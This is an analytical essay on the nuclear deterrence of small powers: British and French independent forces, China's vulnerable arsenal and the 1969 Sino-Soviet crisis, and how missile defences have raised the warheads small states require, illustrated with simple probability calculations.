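In his Athens speech, quoted in Hoell (2026), *Second Centers of Nuclear Decisionmaking*, McNamara argued that a weak force aimed at cities was more likely to frighten its owner than its enemy. In a crisis, a government with such a force would know that using it was "tantamount to suicide" and would back down. Using the force against military targets instead would have almost no effect on the war. A major power could also take measures against a force that was small, inaccurate or exposed on the ground. And if Soviet leaders believed that an American ally might fire independently, they would have a reason to destroy its weapons first.

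McNamara claimed both that nobody would believe the threat to use these forces and that believing it would provoke an attack. The two claims are only just compatible. A 3 per cent chance of a French strike might be too small to protect West Germany, yet large enough to make Soviet commanders want to destroy the French bombers once a war had begun. The pre-emption argument was strong for bombers on a few known airfields but much weaker for submarines at sea.

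The Kennedy administration also had a stake in the conclusion, because it wanted to control any nuclear war that might involve the United States. Many listeners in Athens thought McNamara meant France, and he later denied meaning Britain, but an internal American memorandum said that his remarks applied to the British "with equal force".

The main critic within France was Raymond Aron, a political scientist and former friend of Gallois. Aron came to call Gallois the "world champion of dogmatism". He knew the American literature well and saw some value in a French bomb. He thought it might persuade Washington to discuss strategy seriously, and that it was insurance because nobody could predict what alliances would look like in 20 years. But he opposed de Gaulle's withdrawal from NATO's military command, and argued that the French force was too vulnerable and could do too little damage to deter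 the Soviet Union by itself.

Aron was right by France's own standard for most of the next two decades. In the mid-1960s the force consisted of 36 Mirage IV bombers, each carrying one bomb of about 60 kilotons. Poirier estimated that by 1970 France had an even chance of killing 14 to 18 million Soviet citizens, far fewer than the 45 million its planners wanted to threaten. Tertrais finds that the force could not meet its political leaders' goals until about 1980, after megaton warheads and more submarines had entered service. The 1970 force was less weak by British standards, since an even chance of killing 14 million people amounts to seven million expected deaths, several times the number David Owen later thought more than adequate.

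### Whether a small chance is enough

Gallois accepted that the probability of French retaliation might be low, but thought the penalty so enormous that even a low probability would be enough to deter an attack.

Denis Healey, Defence Secretary from 1964 to 1970, made a similar point in his memoirs. He wrote that it took only a 5 per cent chance of American retaliation to deter the Russians, but a 95 per cent chance to reassure the Europeans. A small risk may be enough to stop an aggressor, because it can avoid the danger by not attacking. An ally cannot avoid the danger and would lose its own cities if deterrence failed, so it has reason to want something close to a guarantee.

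Healey was describing the American guarantee, but his reasoning also applies to small nuclear forces. If 5 per cent credibility is enough to deter an attack, France and Britain need not prove that they would commit national suicide. However, the same figure weakens the case for having such forces at all. French leaders argued that an American president probably would not risk New York for Paris. By Healey's reasoning, the remaining chance that he would was enough to deter the Soviet Union, and the French bomb did more to reassure the French than to restrain Moscow. The figure is a politician's shrewd guess, and nobody can check it.

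Michael Quinlan gave a reason not to rely too heavily on small chances. In his 1980 memorandum on Trident, he warned that Soviet leaders might judge British willpower by the quality of British weapons. If Britain bought a force with only a modest chance of doing intolerable damage, they might infer that there was only a modest chance that Britain would use it. A government that settles for a 20 per cent chance of reaching its targets may therefore also lower the adversary's estimate of its willingness to retaliate.

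### The second centre of decision

British governments justified their force mainly by its effect on an adversary's view of the alliance. If the Soviet Union ever decided that the United States would not use nuclear weapons to save Europe, it would still have to be sure of the same about Britain, which was much closer to the fighting and had more to lose from a Soviet victory. The British force was therefore a "second centre of decision", meaning that an ally could decide separately to use nuclear weapons. Skeffington and Stirrup (2026), in *The Deterrence Theory of Sir Michael Quinlan*, stress that on this view the British force adds to NATO's defence through its independence rather than its size.

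Suppose Soviet leaders see a 50 per cent chance that the United States would retaliate for an attack on Western Europe and a 20 per cent chance that Britain would. If the two decisions are independent, the chance that neither retaliates is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 per cent, so the attacker faces a 60 per cent risk of retaliation instead of 50. A second centre of decision matters more when the American guarantee is weak. If the American chance falls to 5 per cent, Britain raises the total risk from 5 to 24 per cent.

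The decisions would not really be independent. A president who had decided to stay out of a nuclear war would press the prime minister to do the same, and the prime minister would be more reluctant to fire alone, so the true benefit is smaller than calculated. De Gaulle hoped that a French decision to fire would instead draw in the Americans. He told colleagues that French weapons could act as a "starter" for American ones, because once France had used them the war could hardly stay conventional and the United States might have to join in. He compared France to a man walking through an ammunition store with a lighter, who would be the first to die if he lit it but would take everyone else with him. His prime minister, Michel Debré, denied that this was official policy. Beaufre and Aron preferred a milder version, in which the mere existence of the French force made Soviet leaders more cautious.

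NATO later accepted the argument that McNamara had rejected. Allied governments declared at Ottawa in 1974 that the British and French forces strengthened deterrence, and their 2016 Warsaw communiqué referred to "separate centres of decision-making" that complicate an adversary's calculations. Hoell thinks the Cold War record supports this idea. He cites British governments' claims that the Soviet Union had to take their force into account, but they would have said that in any case. His better evidence comes from Soviet commentators in the 1960s, who repeatedly warned that any French use of nuclear weapons would bring massive retaliation. They would have had less reason to do so if they had thought the French force negligible. But Hoell also cites the RAND analyst Thomas Wolfe, whose work allows another reading, that the warnings were aimed at French voters and at divisions within NATO.

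### American missiles and French ones

A second centre of decision is useful only if the adversary believes that centre can act alone. In Sokolski's collection, Quinlan separates two meanings of independence. Independence of decision means a government can fire its weapons whether or not its ally agrees. Independence of procurement means it can also build and maintain them without the ally. Britain chose only independence of decision, while France paid for both kinds.

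Britain at first developed its own ballistic missile, Blue Streak, but abandoned it in 1960, largely because a Soviet attack could destroy land-based missiles in such a small country. The government then arranged to buy Skybolt, an American missile that British bombers could launch from a distance. In late 1962 the United States decided to cancel Skybolt, which put the future of the British deterrent in doubt. President Kennedy and Prime Minister Harold Macmillan met at Nassau in the Bahamas that December. Kennedy offered to keep paying half the cost of Skybolt or to supply an older missile called Hound Dog. Macmillan refused both and insisted on Polaris.

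Macmillan's formal position was weak because American policy since April 1961 had been that Britain should ideally give up nuclear weapons and that Washington should not prolong the life of Britain's bombers. According to Hoell, Kennedy gave way mainly because his officials feared that a refusal would bring down Macmillan's government. Macmillan could also point out that Britain had accepted serious risks for the United States by hosting American bombers since 1948 and American missiles since 1958. Under the agreement, Britain assigned its Polaris submarines to NATO but could take them back when "supreme national interests" were at stake.

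Britain and the United States had already combined their plans for war. From 1959 the Royal Air Force took part in the main American nuclear war plan, and British officers worked at the headquarters in Omaha that prepared it. British bombers were assigned 69 cities and 37 military targets in 1959, and 16 cities and 82 military targets by 1962, which was much closer to what McNamara wanted. Britain also kept a separate plan for fighting alone, aimed at cities. Historians have called this confused, but Quinlan saw no contradiction, because a small force could help with a large American attack on Soviet weapons and still threaten cities if the United States stayed out.

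Britain can decide independently to launch, and it builds its own submarines and warheads, but it cannot make the missiles. This matters little in a sudden crisis in which the United States hesitates, because the submarine on patrol already has its missiles on board, but it matters a great deal in a long quarrel with the United States. The Trident Commission, a cross-party British inquiry, estimated in 2014 that the force would probably last for months rather than years if the United States ended all cooperation. British planners guarded against American caution but not against American hostility, and Quinlan defended this as a sensible economy that left more money for other defences.

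After Nassau, Kennedy offered France Polaris on the same terms as Britain, and de Gaulle turned it down in January 1963. France did not yet have suitable submarines or warheads, so the missiles would have been useless to it. De Gaulle also distrusted the right to withdraw the force from allied command. He said a national force tied into allied communications and command would be hard to pull out during a nuclear war, and that the attempt might paralyse it when France needed it. The United States refused to sell France the Pershing missile or to share technical information that might help its programme.

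France therefore did nearly everything itself. It had bombers in service from 1964 and its first missile submarine on patrol in 1972, four years after Britain's. Fried reports that France now makes its own warheads, missiles, submarines and aircraft, and recycles nuclear material from its existing stock. It did buy some American equipment, including tanker aircraft to refuel its bombers. Quinlan thought the French approach used a lot of money that could have gone to other forces. But no foreign government can end the French deterrent by declining to service it. Tertrais adds that Soviet leaders probably thought France more likely than Britain to act alone. That would make France the more convincing second centre, though French leaders seldom used that argument.

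### The American arsenal in the background

Neither country's theory was ever tested alone, because a Soviet attack on Britain or France during the Cold War would also have risked war with the United States. Some of the strongest supporters of the French force doubted that it could deter the Soviet Union without that added risk. Beaufre thought French doctrine was credible only as part of a wider confrontation between the alliance and the Soviet Union. General Guy Méry, chief of the defence staff in the 1970s, accepted that deterrence of the strong by the weak might fail in a conflict between France and the Soviet Union alone. De Gaulle said in 1963 that American nuclear weapons remained "the essential guarantee of world peace".

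American power strengthened the British and French deterrents in several ways. It made a surprise attack on their small forces riskier, since Soviet leaders could not be sure that the United States would stand by while they destroyed British submarines or French bombers. American forces could also do things that Britain and France could not afford to do, such as attack Soviet missiles. And any damage Britain or France did would matter more to the Soviet Union because it would weaken the country against its American rival. This was the reasoning behind the British five-city figure of 1962, and French officials used the same argument in the 1970s.

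Britain's early nuclear force seems to have done little to deter Soviet threats during the Suez crisis of 1956. The Soviet prime minister, Nikolai Bulganin, threatened Britain with rockets although it had just deployed its first nuclear bombers. The United States opposed the British operation, so the American guarantee was at its weakest. But the bombers were few and had limited range, and Bulganin's threat was only verbal. Hoell reasonably treats the episode as a warning about the limits of a new national force rather than a judgement on second centres of decision.

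Hoell concludes more broadly that American support filled real gaps. Without it, Britain and France would be left with small territories, few kinds of weapon and little ability to respond to a limited nuclear attack. He also suggests that Russia's heavy losses in Ukraine show a tolerance for casualties that could weaken a threat against its cities. That inference is doubtful, because the Russian government's acceptance of many soldiers' deaths over several years in a war it chose to start is weak evidence that it would accept the sudden loss of Moscow. Hoell thinks small forces would still create enough uncertainty to make aggression riskier if the United States withdrew, though less reliably and at greater expense.

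The British and French governments have begun to prepare for less American support. In the Northwood Declaration of 10 July 2025, they described their nuclear forces as independent but able to act in coordination, and set up a joint steering group to oversee that coordination. Each government still decides alone whether to fire, and President Macron kept to that rule when he enlarged the European role of the French force in 2026. The agreement makes it harder for an adversary to assume that one country would stay out of a crisis involving the other. It gives neither country a new weapon, and British submarines still carry American missiles.

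Protecting other countries is also hard to reconcile with French theory. Gallois had insisted that no state would accept destruction for another, and a Polish or Estonian government might ask why this should be true of Washington but not of Paris. Hoell calculates that if France extended its Cold War standard of damage to cover Germany, it would have to threaten 152 million deaths, which equals the combined population of the two countries and exceeds Russia's. Fried points out that France still offers its neighbours no binding promise, so Poland and the Baltic states, which face the most direct Russian threat, have no firmer guarantee than before. By Healey's reckoning, an uncertain French commitment might worry Moscow without convincing Warsaw.

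## Whether enough weapons survive: China's three decades with a vulnerable arsenal

A government that is willing to retaliate still needs weapons that survive the attack. China is the hardest test of whether a small force can survive. From its first nuclear test in October 1964 until the mid-1990s, it had few nuclear weapons, most of them slow to fire, and no nuclear-armed submarine at sea. Its two adversaries, the United States and the Soviet Union, had tens of thousands of warheads and used satellites to search for China's weapons. Neither attacked, and specialists still disagree about how much China's nuclear weapons contributed to that restraint.

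### Few missiles, and slow ones

Fravel and Medeiros, in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (2010), estimate that China had about 75 warheads and some tens of gravity bombs ten years after its first test. They estimate up to 151 warheads for 1985, about a third below Atomic Archive's figure of 222. China carried out 45 nuclear tests between 1964 and 1996, less than 3 per cent of the combined American and Soviet total.

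The device China tested in 1964 sat on a tower and was not a usable weapon. In a second test, in May 1965, China dropped a nuclear bomb from an H-6 bomber, a Chinese version of a Soviet aircraft. The H-6 could in theory have reached Moscow on a one-way flight, but Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of the nuclear and missile programmes, thought it clumsy, slow and vulnerable to enemy radar and missiles.

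Ballistic missiles had a much better chance of reaching their targets. *Certainty of Uncertainty* (Wu 2013), a study from Renmin University in Beijing, describes what each type of missile could do.

| Missile | Range | Date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-2A | 1,250 km | In service 1966 | Crews had to fire it within hours of fuelling |
| DF-3 | 2,650 km | In service 1971 | At least four hours to prepare, and many support trucks |
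| DF-5 | 12,000 km | In service 1981 | Fixed silos, and only four missiles by 1992 |
| DF-4 | 4,750 km | Design settled 1983 | Crews had to bring it out of a cave to fuel and fire it |
| DF-21 | 1,700 km | First fired from a mobile launcher 1985 | Short range |
| JL-1 | 1,700 km | First fired from its own submarine 1987 | Carried by a single noisy submarine |

The DF-3 made up most of the force. Its fuel could be stored, so it did not need a fixed site, but crews had to stand the missile upright before filling it. In 1978 they learned to load the fuel and the oxidiser at the same time, which cut the preparation time from four hours to two and a half. The DF-5 was the first Chinese missile that could reach Washington. For most of the period China had either no missiles that could threaten the American mainland or only four, but by the later 1990s it had about 20 DF-5s.

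China's one missile submarine never went on a deterrent patrol. On land, commanders relied mainly on radio links that a first strike could have disabled. They had no early warning of incoming missiles and no medium- or long-range air defences around the launch sites.

### The ideas behind the force

Mao Zedong called nuclear weapons "paper tigers" but wanted China to have them. In 1956 he said China needed the bomb if it did not want to be bullied. A few months after China's first test, he told the American journalist Edgar Snow that a few bombs would be fine. He reportedly told the French writer André Malraux that once he had six, nobody could bomb his cities. Deng Xiaoping, who led China from the late 1970s, held similar views. He told Canada's prime minister in 1983 that anyone who tried to destroy China would "suffer some retaliation". Neither man is known to have said how many weapons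 had to survive an attack or how much damage they had to do.

After the 1964 test, the Chinese government promised never to use nuclear weapons first. A state that keeps this promise must wait until it has been hit by a nuclear weapon before using its own. It cannot fire its missiles early to avoid losing them, as an American or Soviet commander might have done, so it needs survivable weapons more than other nuclear powers do.

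The best-known statement of what the weapons were for is in Nie's memoirs, where he wrote that China needed *qima de huanji shouduan* in case of a surprise nuclear attack. Wu translates this as "the rudimentary means of counter strike" and takes it to mean that retaliation should be possible, though not certain. Fravel and Medeiros translate it as "the minimum means of counterattacking" and think it expresses a belief in assured retaliation, a posture in which some weapons would survive even the worst surprise attack and be used in response.

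They argue that Chinese leaders always wanted a force that could survive and retaliate, and that China was slow to build one partly because its institutions could not work out what this required. The Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign of political upheaval from 1966 to 1976, cut the authorised staff of the army's main research academy from 1,000 to 300. China's missile force, the Second Artillery, opened its first strategic research office only in 1978 and produced its first systematic study of nuclear operations in the mid-1980s. Until then, weapons scientists turned the leaders' general remarks into plans for missiles. Officers could not question Mao's views, and many could not tell their families what they worked on.

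Jeffrey Lewis, an American specialist on China's arsenal, thinks the force was small because China's leaders believed that a country can deter attack early in its build-up and at low cost, and that the number and readiness of its weapons matter little. Fravel and Medeiros object that he infers this belief from the size of the force. The objection is fair, since a poor and disorganised state would have had a small force whatever its leaders believed. Some of Fravel and Medeiros's own evidence supports Lewis, including Mao's remark about six bombs, but other statements count against him. In 1981 Deng said that China would have more weapons if its adversaries had more, and General Zhang Aiping, soon to be defence minister, called for missiles that could survive a surprise attack and take less time to prepare.

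Goldstein thinks China didn't need assured retaliation because it could rely on first-strike uncertainty, meaning that an attacker could not be sure of destroying every weapon before any was used in reply. Wu agrees that doubt can deter but thinks Goldstein is too optimistic, since a very small doubt might not. He is equally critical of the American scholars Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who argued that the United States could disarm China, because he thinks they assumed perfect intelligence. In Wu's account, the chance of retaliation rose from just above zero after the first test towards 100 per cent, and somewhere in between it became large enough to deter. He looks for the dates at which leaders inside and outside China changed their minds, rather than trying to put a number on that threshold.

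Wu's strongest evidence against the assured-retaliation reading is how China kept its weapons in peacetime. Its leaders stored most warheads away from the missiles and kept the force off alert to prevent an accidental or unauthorised launch. They could easily have made retaliation more likely by relaxing these rules, but chose not to. Fravel and Medeiros show what Chinese leaders hoped to have eventually, but Wu's description better fits the force China had for the first three decades.

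### Hiding and moving

Wu lists four ways to achieve assured retaliation:

- building so many weapons that some are bound to survive;
- keeping at least one very quiet missile submarine at sea at all times;
- keeping missiles in silos ready to launch as soon as sensors detect an attack, at the risk of a false alarm;
- keeping mobile missiles constantly on the move along random routes, which is very hard in practice.

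China did none of these, relying instead on concealment and a more limited kind of mobility. In peacetime its mobile missiles stayed in underground shelters. If Chinese intelligence saw signs that an enemy was preparing to attack, crews would drive the missiles to hidden sites, camouflage them and wait for orders. Drivers were to stop and cover their vehicles whenever a foreign satellite was due overhead. Crews could also stay underground through the attack and then roll the missiles out. Engineers spent more than ten years building a network of tunnels for this purpose, which they finished in 1995. They also disguised the DF-5 silos.

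Imperfect concealment can still deter, because the attacker doesn't know what it has missed. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft flew 1,460 strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles, and there is no evidence that they destroyed a single launcher. Wu warns against applying this record directly to China, which American intelligence watched far more closely in peacetime than it had watched Iraq.

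China relied on secrecy far more than the superpowers did. Under their arms control treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile silos were. They could do so safely because each had far more weapons than the other could destroy at once. If China had published the locations of four silos, an attacker would have had the information it needed to destroy them.

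The plan's weakness was that it needed warning. Missiles sheltered apart from their warheads are hard to use after a sudden attack, because crews might find the shelter entrances blocked or the warhead store destroyed.

### The arithmetic of survival

Suppose that an attacker can destroy any given missile 95 times out of 100, so that each has a 5 per cent chance of surviving. If each missile's fate is independent of the others', the chance that at least one of *n* missiles survives is

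1 − 0.95ⁿ

With four missiles, the number of DF-5s in 1992, this comes to about 19 per cent, rising to about 64 per cent with 20 missiles. To be 95 per cent sure of destroying all 20, an attacker would need a 99.7 per cent chance of destroying each one. The 5 per cent figure is only an illustration, but the calculation shows why a few extra missiles can matter so much to a small force, and why Goldstein's argument is plausible even when each weapon would probably be destroyed.

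An attacker also has to weigh whether the surviving missiles would be launched and reach their targets. Suppose it sees a 50 per cent chance that Chinese leaders would order retaliation, and has no missile defences. Its risk of losing a city to the four DF-5s is then about 9 per cent. That is enough to deter it if losing a city would be 20 times as bad as the prize is good, but not if it would be only ten times as bad.

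Assuming independence overstates the chance that some missiles would survive. Chinese missiles shared several weaknesses, and an attacker that exploited one of them might have disabled the whole force. The missiles could fire only from sites surveyed in advance, so an enemy that found and destroyed all the sites would not need to find the missiles. The separate warhead stores and the radio links were also shared weaknesses.

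Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the attacker has found such a weakness and will destroy every missile. Otherwise, each missile has a 10 per cent chance of surviving. The average chance for each missile is still 5 per cent, but the chance that at least one of 20 survives falls from 64 to 44 per cent. Building more missiles can't raise it above 50 per cent. Under these conditions, a second set of radio links or a new group of launch sites might strengthen the deterrent more than another 20 missiles would.

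### The crisis of 1969

On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a small disputed island in the Ussuri River, killing 31 of them. Gerson (2010) argues in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* that Mao meant the ambush as a warning, after a Soviet military build-up on the border and the invasion of Czechoslovakia the year before. The vast Soviet nuclear arsenal did not deter him, and neither it nor China's own weapons seems to have played much part in his decision.

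The Soviet response was much stronger than Mao expected. After a larger battle on the island on 15 March, the Soviet government offered talks but also made nuclear threats. In a Mandarin radio broadcast, it asked what Mao had to counter Soviet rockets. In August, Soviet troops killed 38 Chinese soldiers in Xinjiang, in China's far west. Five days later Boris Davydov, a diplomat at the Soviet embassy in Washington, asked an American official over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified American documents, identifies Davydov as a KGB officer.

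Chinese leaders had dismissed the earlier threats. They changed their minds after 27 August, when the director of the CIA told reporters that Moscow had been asking other communist governments how they would react to an attack. On 11 September Premier Zhou Enlai met his Soviet counterpart, Alexei Kosygin, at Beijing airport, and the two governments soon agreed to negotiate. Mao and his defence minister, Lin Biao, then feared that the talks were cover for a surprise attack, and that the Soviet delegation's aircraft might be carrying nuclear weapons. Mao left the capital. On 18 October Lin put China's nuclear forces on alert, the only time they have been. His order included DF-3 missiles that were not yet operational.

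The force he alerted was tiny. The CIA thought China had fewer than ten DF-2 missiles and a handful of bombers, and the missiles could reach only a few cities in the Soviet Far East. Mao had told an Australian communist in November 1968 that China was "in a sense, still a non-nuclear power".

How close the Soviet Union came to a nuclear attack on China is uncertain. Much of the evidence comes from Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected to the United States. According to Shevchenko, the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to use very large nuclear weapons without restriction to remove the Chinese threat for good. Nikolai Ogarkov, a senior officer, objected that a massive strike would mean world war, while a few bombs would leave a huge country determined to fight on. Wu concludes that the Soviet leadership seriously considered a nuclear attack. Gerson accepts that planners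 probably examined one, but finds no evidence that the leadership seriously contemplated carrying it out. He thinks the threats were meant to force China to negotiate, which they did. He also thinks Moscow may have considered a conventional air strike more seriously.

Lüthi (2012), in *Restoring Chaos to History*, doubts that China, the Soviet Union or the United States followed a planned policy towards the others in 1969. If he is right, Gerson may overstate how planned the Soviet threats were.

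Wu and Gerson agree that Moscow was restrained most by the prospect of a "people's war", Mao's doctrine of drawing an invader into a long guerrilla struggle against the whole population. At the airport Zhou told Kosygin that China would treat an attack on its nuclear bases as war and fight to the end. He did not threaten nuclear retaliation, and even reminded Kosygin how limited China's nuclear weapons were. Soviet leaders feared that millions of Chinese soldiers would cross the border, but Vitaly Shlykov, who oversaw Soviet military intelligence estimates in the early 1970s, later recalled that China's nuclear potential had not frightened them.

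Some evidence points the other way. American officials thought at the time that Moscow could not be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon, and the CIA counted nuclear retaliation among the risks of an attack. These were American guesses about Soviet thinking, but Shlykov's account is also limited evidence because it is one man's memory. Uncertainty about whether a first strike would succeed may have contributed a little to the Soviet decision not to attack, though Soviet leaders had stronger reasons for it. A Chinese magazine claimed in 2010 that an American threat of nuclear war had saved China, but Gerson found nothing in the archives to support this. The Nixon administration had decided to stay neutral.

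Wu argues that the crisis shows how much uncertainty is too little to deter an attack. His conclusion depends on his view that Moscow seriously considered a nuclear attack. If the threats were a bluff, there was no attack to deter, and the episode cannot show where the threshold lay. It is clearer that China's weapons attracted danger before they offered much protection, because the Soviet soundings were about attacking its nuclear installations. McNamara had warned that weak national forces carried this risk. China could also threaten an invader with its vast territory and some 700 million people, so its experience is a poor precedent for a smaller country with a few exposed missiles.

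### When others began to believe in the deterrent

The United States did not take the Chinese force very seriously at first either. In August 1971 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, said privately that the United States had some ability to disarm China, though none to disarm the Soviet Union. But by 1974 American intelligence analysts judged that China had "a modest but credible nuclear retaliatory capability" against the Soviet Union, thanks to concealment, mobility and hardened sites. Wu cites a Russian military scholar, Viktor Stefashin, who thought China had acquired substantial nuclear forces only in 1974.

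The change came with the DF-3, of which China had only about 25. Wu calls the threshold surprisingly low. A state could cross it with a few mobile missiles that could reach an adversary's territory or bases, and some effort to hide them. But his evidence for Soviet opinion is thin, because Soviet intelligence estimates from the period are not available and Stefashin was writing 20 years later. The American estimate also concerned what China could do to the Soviet Union, because no Chinese missile could yet reach the American mainland.

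Chinese leaders took about ten years longer to believe in their own deterrent. Until the late 1970s, missile units could not launch without help from the factories or the test ranges. Zhou warned that the Second Artillery might become an "empty shell". Each year, when experienced soldiers left the army, the force could not operate its missiles for about six months. One unit launched a missile without help in March 1977, but it was an old type that was going out of service. A year later Deng still called the arsenal "symbolic" and said that China would rely on people's war against an invasion. The Second Artillery did not go on regular combat duty until 1984, and Chinese leaders then began to speak of their ability to retaliate.

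Satellite photographs can't easily show whether a missile's crew knows how to fire it, so American and Soviet analysts assumed that deployed missiles worked. Wu thinks this helped to keep the peace, because each side overestimated the other's strength and so had a reason for caution. But a well-placed spy or an intercepted message could have revealed how unready China's force was, which would have weakened the deterrent even if the number of missiles stayed the same.

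The force remained vulnerable even after Chinese leaders came to trust it. *Living with Uncertainty* (Wu 2020) used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to test how China's force would have fared against the Soviet Union in 1984 and the United States in 2000 and 2010. In all three cases, Chinese retaliation was "far from assured". China's leaders evidently accepted a large risk of losing all their nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, and for a long time did not spend the money to reduce it.

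### The British and French alternative

Britain and France dealt with the problem of survival by putting missiles on submarines, and both eventually kept at least one of these submarines on patrol at all times. Unlike a Chinese missile in a tunnel, a submarine that is already hidden does not depend on warning of an attack.

If a submarine on patrol has a 95 per cent chance of escaping detection, there is a 95 per cent chance that all 16 of its missiles survive. A country would need 59 land-based missiles, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of surviving, to be equally sure that at least one would survive. But an enemy that learned to track the submarine could destroy the whole deterrent at sea with one attack, and a second submarine on patrol would give only partial protection if the same technique could find both.

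China had trouble following this course. Its JL-1 missile failed three times in a row in 1985 when fired from the submarine built to carry it. US naval intelligence rated both that submarine and its successor noisy. Continuous patrols would also have meant giving a crew at sea permanent charge of missiles with warheads fitted, which was hard to reconcile with the leaders' insistence on political control. China therefore continued to rely mainly on land-based missiles, whose safety depended on how well the United States could find them. Cunningham and Fravel (2015), in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, warned that American advances might push China to enlarge its force, which it has since done.

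## Why the minimum keeps rising: missile defence and the arsenal increases of 2021 to 2026

A warhead that survives a first strike may still not reach its target, because its missile may malfunction or the attacker may shoot it down. A government can make its own missiles more reliable, but the strength of missile defences depends on how much a richer adversary spends on them.

Let A be the number of warheads that must arrive, r the share that work, and q the chance that a working warhead gets past the defences. The number of warheads W that the state must be able to fire is

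W = A / (r × q)

A state with a fixed aim needs more warheads as its adversary's defences improve. Suppose that ten warheads must arrive and 80 per cent of the state's warheads work, which is close to what British planners assumed for Polaris in 1965. The state needs about 14 warheads if the defences let 90 per cent of the working ones through, 25 if they let half through, and 63 if they let only a fifth through.

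These figures are averages. A state that fires 25 warheads, each with a 40 per cent chance of arriving, has only about a 58 per cent chance of getting ten or more through. To raise that chance to 90 per cent, it needs to fire about 33.

A government facing better defences can build more warheads, use decoys and other devices to raise q, or aim at places the adversary has not defended. British governments considered all three in the 1970s.

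### Moscow's defences and Chevaline

The Soviet Union began to install interceptor missiles around Moscow in the 1960s. In 1967 a British study found a 96 per cent chance that two Polaris submarines firing at 30 cities would hit 20 of them, but only if there were no effective missile defences. By then the government knew that Polaris would need improving.

In January 1972 the Defence Secretary, Lord Carrington, ordered a study of what the British force was for. Until then the "Moscow criterion" had meant the ability to destroy the five largest Soviet cities. Ainslie shows that the study led the Ministry of Defence to redefine it as the ability to penetrate Moscow's defences, which Admiral Peter Hill-Norton, the chief of the defence staff, called "the overriding factor". Officials argued that the Soviet Union had revealed what it valued most by choosing to defend it. They reasoned that a force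 able to hit defended targets could therefore do unacceptable damage, whereas nobody could prove that hitting undefended ones would be enough.

This reasoning allowed the Soviet Union to set Britain's requirement. Each improvement in Moscow's defences made the British force less adequate, even if Soviet leaders would have dreaded the loss of Leningrad just as much. British officials also read too much into where the interceptors were. In 1977 Michael Quinlan wrote that the interceptors could only be meant for attacks by countries other than the United States, because the United States could easily swamp them. If so, Moscow's defences were partly a response to the British threat against Moscow, and British officials then took them as proof that Moscow was the right target.

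A ministry assessment in June 1973 put the chance of getting 12 Polaris warheads past the defences at 45 to 88 per cent. Thin Pinstriped Line's *The Bomber Will Not Always Get Through* (2025), a post on a British defence blog, states that as the defences improved, analysts gave Polaris no chance of getting any warhead through. The navy wanted to replace Polaris with Poseidon, a newer American missile that would have let each submarine carry 208 warheads, with 13 on each of its 16 missiles. For political reasons, ministers chose to modify Polaris instead, in the programme later called Chevaline.

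Each Polaris missile carried three warheads that fell close together, so one nuclear-armed interceptor exploding in space might have destroyed them all. Chevaline's designers removed one warhead and hardened the other two against radiation. They used the freed space for a small manoeuvring craft that released decoys. Soviet defenders would see a cloud of objects on radar and have to fire at all of them or guess which were warheads. Because the change cut the number of warheads by a third, the share getting through had to rise by more than half, for example from 40 per cent to more than 60 per cent, before Britain gained anything.

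Conservative and Labour governments kept Chevaline secret from Parliament until January 1980, when Francis Pym disclosed it and put the cost at about £1 billion. Officials did not think it was secret from Moscow, and Quinlan assumed in a draft letter of September 1977 that the Soviet Union "will know that we are developing an improved capability". The upgrade could not have deterred Soviet leaders if they had not known about it.

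From 1976 until Chevaline entered service in 1982, Britain could be sure of doing the required damage to Moscow only when it had two submarines on patrol, which a fleet of four could not always provide. In March 1976 Lord Carver, by then chief of the defence staff, recommended either attacking Moscow from the Mediterranean or aiming at ten other cities. By June the ministry thought five of those cities would be enough. For six years Britain often relied on a threat that fell short of its own criterion. Quinlan thought this acceptable only as a temporary measure.

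Ministers argued about the Moscow criterion at the October 1977 meeting that led to the Duff-Mason study. Sceptics said Soviet leaders could not be certain of stopping every missile aimed at Moscow, even if Britain left Polaris as it was. The main reply was that Britain could not hide a decision to abandon the criterion, and that admitting it would weaken the whole deterrent. The government had treated the ability to hit Moscow as the test of a credible force for years, so abandoning that test would have looked like failure.

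The next force had spare capacity. When ministers agreed to buy the Trident D5 in January 1982, they planned submarines with 16 missile tubes but only 12 missiles, so that they could add more if the Soviet Union improved its defences or hardened its bunkers.

### French warheads and the ABM Treaty

From 1985, France's new M4 submarine missile carried six warheads, where earlier French missiles had carried one, so a submarine with 16 missiles could launch 96 warheads instead of 16. More warheads can exhaust a missile defence's limited supply of interceptors, after which every remaining warhead gets through.

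The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 1972 and tightened it in 1974 to limit each side to 100 interceptors at a single site. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow, while the United States chose Grand Forks, North Dakota, and closed the site almost as soon as it was finished. The superpowers wanted to preserve their ability to retaliate against each other, but the treaty was at least as valuable to Britain, France and China, which had not signed it.

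Suppose the defenders fire two interceptors at each warhead and always destroy it. With 100 interceptors they can stop 50 warheads, so a small state that wants ten to arrive needs 60 that work, or 75 in all if 80 per cent work. If the defenders had 300 interceptors, the state would need 200 warheads in all. Under the treaty, small nuclear states knew the maximum number of interceptors they would face at Moscow, and every other Soviet city was undefended. The treaty also weakened the British argument of 1972, because the Soviet Union could no longer defend Leningrad, however much it valued the city.

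The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and no agreement has replaced it. A government designing a missile to last 30 years now has to guess how many interceptors the missile will face at the end of that time.

### Britain since 2021

In March 2021 the British government raised the upper limit on its stockpile from 225 warheads to 260. An earlier government had planned to lower it to 180 by the mid-2020s. Ministers blamed a worsening security environment, including new technological and doctrinal threats, but published no calculation to support the new limit. They also stopped disclosing how many warheads and missiles Britain had, a policy their successors reaffirmed in 2023 and 2025. Kristensen and Korda doubt that the stockpile grew in 2025 but expect it to grow later. The secrecy will make any increase hard to confirm.

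If Britain raised its limit only to counter better defences, the increase would offset only a modest improvement in them. A 16 per cent larger force makes up for a fall from 90 to about 78 per cent in the share of warheads that get through. The higher limit might also let Britain keep old and new warheads side by side while it replaces its present design with Astraea.

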